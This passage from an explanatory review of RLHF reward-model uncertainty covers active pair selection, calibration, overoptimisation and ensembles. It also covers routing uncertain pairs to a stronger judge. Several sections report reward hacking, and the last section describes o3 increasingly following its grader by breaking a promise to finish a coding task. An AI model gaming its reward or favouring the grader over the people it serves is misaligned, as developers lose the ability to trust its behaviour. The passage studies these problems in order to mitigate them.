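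The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. Gleave and Irving needed the true probabilities to test the disagreement between members, but human labels don't reveal them. They therefore trained one reward model on the full human dataset and used it as a simulated judge. They drew labels from its predictions, trained ensembles on some of them, and measured how far each ensemble's prediction was from the judge's probability.

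The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose to only 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Assuming a roughly bell-shaped relationship, if two pairs were picked at random, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error only about 62% of the time.

Even accurate error bars wouldn't give a correlation of 1, because a prediction with a wide error bar can be right by luck. If errors followed bell curves of exactly the stated widths, and those widths typically varied by a factor of about 1.6, the correlation would be around 0.4. The widths could therefore have been accurate even though the correlation was only 0.36, but disagreement was still a weak guide to which predictions were wrong.

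In a separate experiment with real human labels, Gleave and Irving tested several rules for choosing which pairs to compare, and none was significantly better than random selection over five runs. They used each rule to select 4,096 comparisons for a model with 417 million parameters. For each label, they drew 16 pairs at random and kept the one the rule ranked highest. One rule favored the pair closest to even odds, another the pair with the most disagreement among ensemble members, and a third used Thompson sampling, which bases the choice on a randomly drawn ensemble member.

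For the near-tie rule, Gleave and Irving blame judgement noise, which varied a lot between pairs and often outweighed the epistemic uncertainty. For the other two rules, they suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Starting from one model reduces the number of labels needed but makes the ensemble less varied. They suggested training several separate language models or using much larger ensembles. The experiment covered only summaries, where random selection may have been hard to beat. Melo and colleagues' later experiments on Reddit summaries also found no benefit from information gain until they kept the selected prompts varied.

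### How choosing pairs changes calibration

Selecting pairs by their content changes which pairs judges compare, but not how they would judge any particular pair. Selection therefore doesn't bias a reward model that can represent the judges' true probabilities. It only makes the estimates more precise for some kinds of pair than for others. But no reward model is exactly right, and one that can't fit every kind of pair will fit the selected kinds best.

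Suppose judges prefer the more detailed of two responses 73% of the time, whether it has one extra detail or three. The reward model wrongly assumes that every extra detail adds the same amount to the reward. A quarter of all pairs differ by one detail and the rest by three. A selection rule that looks for near-ties picks only the pairs that differ by one detail, because the model expects those to be closest. With plenty of labels, the results would be:

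| Pairs | Judges' actual rate | Prediction after random selection | Prediction after selecting near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra detail | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| Three extra details | 73% | 75% | 95% |
| ECE over all pairs | | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Selecting near-ties more than triples the expected calibration error (ECE). But a check on the selected pairs would give an ECE of zero, because the model fits those pairs perfectly. The error shows up only in pairs the selection rule avoided. Error bars calculated from the model wouldn't reveal the error either, because they assume the model's form is correct. Adaptive pairing of school essays also gave a false impression of reliability.

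Selected pairs can also make a model look worse than it is. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) shows that when a rule picks mostly difficult cases, testing a classifier on some of them strongly underestimates its accuracy, because easy cases are missing. Muldrew and colleagues found that the policy was confidently wrong on many of the pairs their large-margin rule selected, while random pairs were spread fairly evenly across the predicted probabilities. A calibration check on the large-margin pairs would have exaggerated the policy's overconfidence.

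Detecting either kind of distortion requires a held-out set of pairs drawn at random from those the reward model will have to score, labelled by the same kind of judges and never used for training or selection. With 1,000 such pairs divided equally into ten groups, each group's observed rate would have a standard error of at most 0.05. That is more labels than a selection rule saves if it saves only a few hundred, but the same set can be used to compare many rules.

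If a rule selects some kinds of pair too often, giving those pairs less weight can correct the imbalance, as Chatbot Arena does. However, *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that selection bias can help when a large neural network trains on relatively little data. Removing the bias may therefore make predictions worse, which is another reason to check them on random pairs.

### Calibration after active and random selection

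No published study seems to compare the expected calibration error (ECE) of language reward models after active and random selection. Yang and colleagues trained on complete datasets, and Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules by benchmark scores.

The closest experiment, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), used simulated robots. Zhou and Biyik trained small reward models on 68 comparisons between short movement sequences, choosing the last 60 either at random or actively, by expected information gain. They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty. Their own method, which keeps a Gaussian distribution over 200 combinations of the network's weights and updates it after each label, had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). An ensemble with active selection had the lowest Brier score, the average squared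 difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

Zhou and Biyik use these results to compare the methods and don't discuss whether active selection itself improved calibration. The evidence for that would be weak anyway, because the calibration scores come from three runs on a single walking task with computer-generated labels. Their dataset also always lists the preferred item second, which could distort the ECE unless the calculation accounted for it. When they used labels from crowd workers, active selection no longer improved the reward models' predictions with any of the five methods.

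Image recognition provides clearer figures. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, measured the ECE of image classifiers on ordinary test images, averaged over ten runs:

| Images | Share of labelling rounds completed | Random | Least confident prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 0.121 | 0.123 | 0.109 |
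| Handwritten digits | 100% | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Clothing | 25% | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.252 |
| Clothing | 100% | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.175 |
| Animals and vehicles | 25% | 0.338 | 0.345 | 0.338 |
| Animals and vehicles | 100% | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.272 |

Early on, active selection had little effect on calibration or slightly worsened it. By the end, both active rules had a lower ECE than random selection on all three datasets. Part of the improvement probably came from higher accuracy, since an overconfident classifier becomes better calibrated if it is right more often. On the digits, accuracy was 95.5% with either active rule, compared with 93.2% with random selection. The improvement may not carry over to reward models. More data can justify near-certainty about a photo of a cat, which has one correct label, but judges will keep disagreeing about near-ties however much data there is.

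For language, the nearest evidence comes from the Chatbot Arena experiment by Du and colleagues. Besides regret and accuracy, they measured cross-entropy on held-out human choices, the same loss used to train reward models. Lower is better, and giving each response a 50% chance scores 0.693. The starting model scored 0.6752. Training on new labels for random pairs lowered this to 0.6727, and D-optimal selection lowered it to 0.6703, but near-tie selection raised it to 0.6784. Cross-entropy depends on both calibration and how well a model tells good responses from bad, so these figures don't show which of the two got worse under near-tie selection.

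## Reward uncertainty and reward hacking

Calibration tests use a fixed set of pairs, but training keeps moving the policy toward responses with higher scores. Some responses score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and training favors both. Error bars on the scores could help by showing which high scores not to trust.

### How optimisation finds errors

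Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error of the same size to each score. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will then score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that lead is real quality. The other half is error, even though the reward model's errors average zero over all responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell-shaped quality and errors:

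real share of the lead = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Errors of this kind waste part of the effort, but choosing from more responses still gives better ones on average. Real quality can decline when the score for a rare kind of response has an unusually large error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example in which a model writes a good response (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and an odd one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% some superficial feature. If only the odd response has this feature, the good, mediocre and odd responses score 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

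The table shows what happens when a program picks the highest-scoring of several responses, a method called best-of-n.

| Responses to choose from | Chance of picking the odd one | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The score keeps rising, while true quality rises at first and then falls below where it started. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem, because the reward model ranks the two common responses correctly. Labelling random pairs would also be slow to correct it, since only about 4% of them include the odd response.

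Training a policy has a similar effect. With the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, that response's odds relative to any other are 2.7 times too high when β is 1, and about 22,000 times too high when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the resulting loss of true reward, in which the reward model's error appears in the same exponential.

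### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern, which they call overoptimisation, with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters as the simulated judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. These curves fitted the results:

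best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d),

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b would double both the distance the policy could move before quality declined and the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

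Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement over training once, whereas four times as many comparisons helped substantially. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data were equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data. They didn't vary how the pairs were chosen, but if this also held for selected pairs, a selection rule that lowered the loss with fewer labels would also make the reward model harder to exploit.

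*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset. Nobody can therefore calculate how much a saving of, say, a third of the labels would delay the peak in the gold score.

### Penalising disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether an ensemble could prevent the decline. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random starting point for the final layer and a different data order. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows the results of each method for three invented responses, with a multiple of 0.5.

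| Response | True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and familiar | 2 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by some members | 0 | 6, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Overrated by all members | 0 | 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Averaging ranks the response with mixed scores above the good one. Both cautious rules rank the good one higher, but no rule detects the response that every member overrates.

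Coste and colleagues also used a gold reward model as the judge, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, ensembles of small reward models improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under the cautious rules, the gold score did not decline even with 12,500 responses to choose from, but under averaging it did decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small distance penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

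These conditions favoured an ensemble. The reversed labels were random mistakes, which affect members differently, and the judge could not be biased because its scores defined true quality.

### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in reward training.

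The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but when two with separate pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ensembles benefited from this variety. When the largest reward models were used for best-of-n selection on summaries of Reddit posts, the results beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining also reduced explicit reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but didn't eliminate it.

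Some of the remaining errors were easy to see. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote lists in about half its answers, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When a separate set of reward models rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. The reward models in each ensemble consistently scored these changes as improvements, so measuring disagreement between them did not reveal the errors.

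The lists and the long summaries seem to have different causes. The answers people preferred contained lists as often as the ones they rejected, so the reward models probably scored lists higher because of how they generalized to new responses. Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers could correct that. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training turned this slight preference into a large increase in length.

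Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move far from that data, into a region where all the ensemble members make the same mistake. The researchers recommend uncertainty estimates that explicitly account for distance from the training data.

### Calling a stronger judge

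Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use an estimate of this kind to send uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 rather than to lower uncertain rewards. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before giving a verdict, is more accurate than an ordinary reward model but too slow to use on every pair.

Their reward model reads a prompt and both responses together and estimates the difference in reward. It started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on 6,766 human comparisons from a dataset called HelpSteer2-Preference. Its uncertainty score is

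u = √(1 + 10v), where v = φᵀΣφ.

φ is a list of features describing the pair. Σ is the inverse of the Fisher information from the training pairs, plus a small constant for stability, so v is the same kind of variance as in D-optimal design. The features come from an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as inputs become less like the training examples. The method also constrains a layer of the network to help preserve these distances. It therefore needs only one model rather than an ensemble.

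The score is close to 1 for a pair like many in the training data and higher for an unfamiliar one. A router keeps the reward model's estimate if the score is at or below a threshold and otherwise sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, whose verdict is converted to a reward difference of 2, −2 or 0 for a win, loss or tie. With a threshold of 1.3, the router sends pairs to DeepSeek-R1 when v exceeds 0.069, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.26 in the reward difference.

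Xu and colleagues deliberately leave judgement noise out of u. They therefore leave familiar pairs that are nearly tied to the reward model instead of sending them to a stronger judge, which may not be able to settle a question on which people are evenly split.

### Better accuracy for the same number of calls

Xu and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty score was useful by comparing it with a router that sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random. They used RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs, and RM-Bench, which has 11,943 pairs designed to expose reward models that favour style over content.

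| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy: uncertain pairs | Accuracy: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
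| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, the uncertainty router achieved 86% of the improvement from judging every pair, with 42.5% of the calls. On RM-Bench, it achieved 69% with 44.1% of the calls.

DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls took more time with the uncertainty router. Sending 24.1% of RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 took 540 seconds with the uncertainty router and 361 with the random one. In about 540 seconds, the random router could send 42.5% of the pairs, but its accuracy was still only 89.1%, compared with 90.6% for the uncertainty router. On RM-Bench, interpolating between the results suggests that the uncertainty router leads by about two points for the same time.

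The hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style, is the most relevant to reward hacking. The reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, raised this to 65.3%, still well below the 78.9% DeepSeek-R1 scored on its own. Many of the pairs that the reward model got wrong must therefore have been below the uncertainty threshold. A policy could exploit such confident mistakes without triggering a call to the judge.

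### Results for the trained policy

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train a policy on 19,456 prompts, with four responses to each. A response's training signal is its average reward difference from the other three. Suppose the reward model puts a response 1, 1 and 3 points ahead of the others, for an average of 1.67. If the last estimate is uncertain and the judge prefers the other response, the 3 becomes −2 and the average drops to zero, so a single verdict can stop training from reinforcing an overrated response.

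The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval's are adjusted for response length.

| Routing | Share sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | — | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Uncertain pairs | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Random pairs | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
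| Uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Uncertainty routing did better in every comparison here, but the evidence is much weaker than for accuracy. Its leads on Arena-Hard are 1.2 to 2.4 points, and each score has a confidence interval of about ±2 points. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the random router was slightly ahead at the lowest number of calls and behind at the other two.

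GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmarks, so the policies could not have gained simply by exploiting DeepSeek-R1's errors. The responses also didn't get longer, whereas they often do when a policy exploits a reward model. But Xu and colleagues didn't track quality as optimisation continued, so the experiment can't show whether routing delayed or prevented a decline.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

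More recent work has returned to penalties. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be if an adversary can shift the reward distribution at a cost. For bell-shaped uncertainty, the answer is

adjusted reward = average − variance / 2β.

They set β to the strength of the policy's distance penalty, so this version needs no separate setting. If β is 1, it matches Coste and colleagues' rule with a multiple of 0.5, and the response with scores of 6, 4, 3, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. If β is 0.1, the response gets −15, far below the lowest score any member gave it, a problem Hahami and colleagues warn about. Their exact formula, which doesn't assume a bell curve, gives about 1.1 with the same β.

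If the starting assumption is instead that a response should get credit for possibly being excellent, the same variance is added to the average instead of subtracted, and the response gets 4.8 when β is 1. The variance alone therefore doesn't determine whether a policy should avoid an uncertain response or try it more often. The paper is purely theoretical and tests neither version.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, reduce the influence of uncertain rewards instead of subtracting from them. Their method modifies GRPO, a training method that measures each response's score against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8 and a rambling one scores 20, which raises the group's average to 9. GRPO would discourage the concise answer slightly and strongly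 encourage the rambling one. Pan and colleagues multiply each response's training signal by

signal variance / (signal variance + variance of this response's error).

If the rambling answer's score is very uncertain, its weight falls almost to zero. But the formula still uses the ordinary average of 9, so the concise answer remains below average and training still discourages it.

Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of UltraFeedback that each method was most certain about, theirs explained 79.4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 77.0% for the best alternative. They leave wider tests of policy training to future work and note that the error bars may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the calibration data.

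Other proposals differ in what they treat as uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar responses when picking the best of several. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards for both the model's own uncertainty and uncertainty about people's preferences. Discounting for the second kind could make a policy avoid responses on which people reasonably disagree, even if the reward model has measured the disagreement accurately.

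### Choosing labels, calling a judge and lowering rewards

These methods can start from the same uncertainty estimate but use it differently. Suppose the members of an ensemble disagree about a response's score. A selection rule would have a judge compare the response with another, and the new label would change the scores of similar responses. A router would also get a verdict, but in Xu and colleagues' method the verdict affects only that pair's training signal, not the reward model. They suggest retraining the reward model on these verdicts as an extension. A penalty would lower the response's score without anyone checking whether the response was good.

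The error bar also has to meet different requirements in each use. Choosing a batch to label requires an error bar that helps select informative pairs without including many similar ones. Deciding when to call a judge requires one that helps find pairs that the reward model gets wrong and the judge gets right. For a penalty, the size of the error bar matters as well as the ranking, because the variance is subtracted directly from the reward.

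Success in one use is therefore not evidence of success in another. Gleave and Irving found that using ensemble disagreement to choose what to label worked no better than chance, but Coste and colleagues found a similar kind of ensemble useful for penalties. The uses can also conflict, because a penalty trains the policy to produce fewer uncertain responses, which are the ones a selection rule would prioritize for labeling.

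No published experiment seems to have trained one reward model on random pairs and another on the same number of actively selected pairs, then compared how far a policy could optimise against each before real quality declined. Tests by Oh and colleagues came close and detected Gemma-2B's collapse, but they used online DPO, which doesn't use a reward model learned from the selected pairs.

The missing experiment could use Gao and colleagues' method. The reward models would have the same candidate responses, label budget and training settings, and differ only in which pairs the gold model labelled. The gold score's peak would then show whether selection had made the reward model harder to exploit. The result isn't obvious. Melikidze and colleagues warn that their method may amplify judges' biases, and that the stronger reward models it aims to produce may increase the risk of reward hacking.

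### When the judges share a bias

More labels reduce random error but not a bias that all the judges share. In the earlier example of judges who add 0.5 for length, 100 comparisons of equally good responses would put the longer one's advantage at about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error would fall to 0.02, but the reward model's estimate would still be about 0.5 instead of the correct value of zero.

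This also weakens the protection that error bars provide. As the standard error shrinks, an uncertainty penalty gets smaller and a router calls the stronger judge less often, so the policy can exploit the bias more easily. Enlarging the ensemble doesn't help either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors average out, but the policy approaches the one that their shared bias would produce.

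Correcting the bias requires information from outside the judges' choices, such as labels from people who don't share it, or an assumption about what the bias looks like. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their reward model builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress misleading associations with length or style. They report substantially less overoptimisation. But if judges consistently reward length, comparisons alone can't show whether length is a bias or something people value.

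### Policies that follow the grader

A policy trained with an unbiased reward model might still behave as its developers intend only because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this policy behaves identically to one that does so for the right reason, so developers cannot tell the two apart by their reward, no matter how many more comparisons they collect.

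Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by training two copies of a model on different invented documents about what its grader rewards. In one test, the first copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The more the first copy broke the promise compared with the second, the more the model was following the grader.

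They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of coding style, such as whether it used single or double quotation marks, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

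The o3 run used capability tasks rather than a reward model learned from human comparisons, and Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the number or choice of labels. Their results therefore don't show how strongly preference training produces this tendency. Better-chosen comparisons can make the grader more accurate, but if a policy follows the grader, nothing would make it behave as intended where the grader is absent or wrong.
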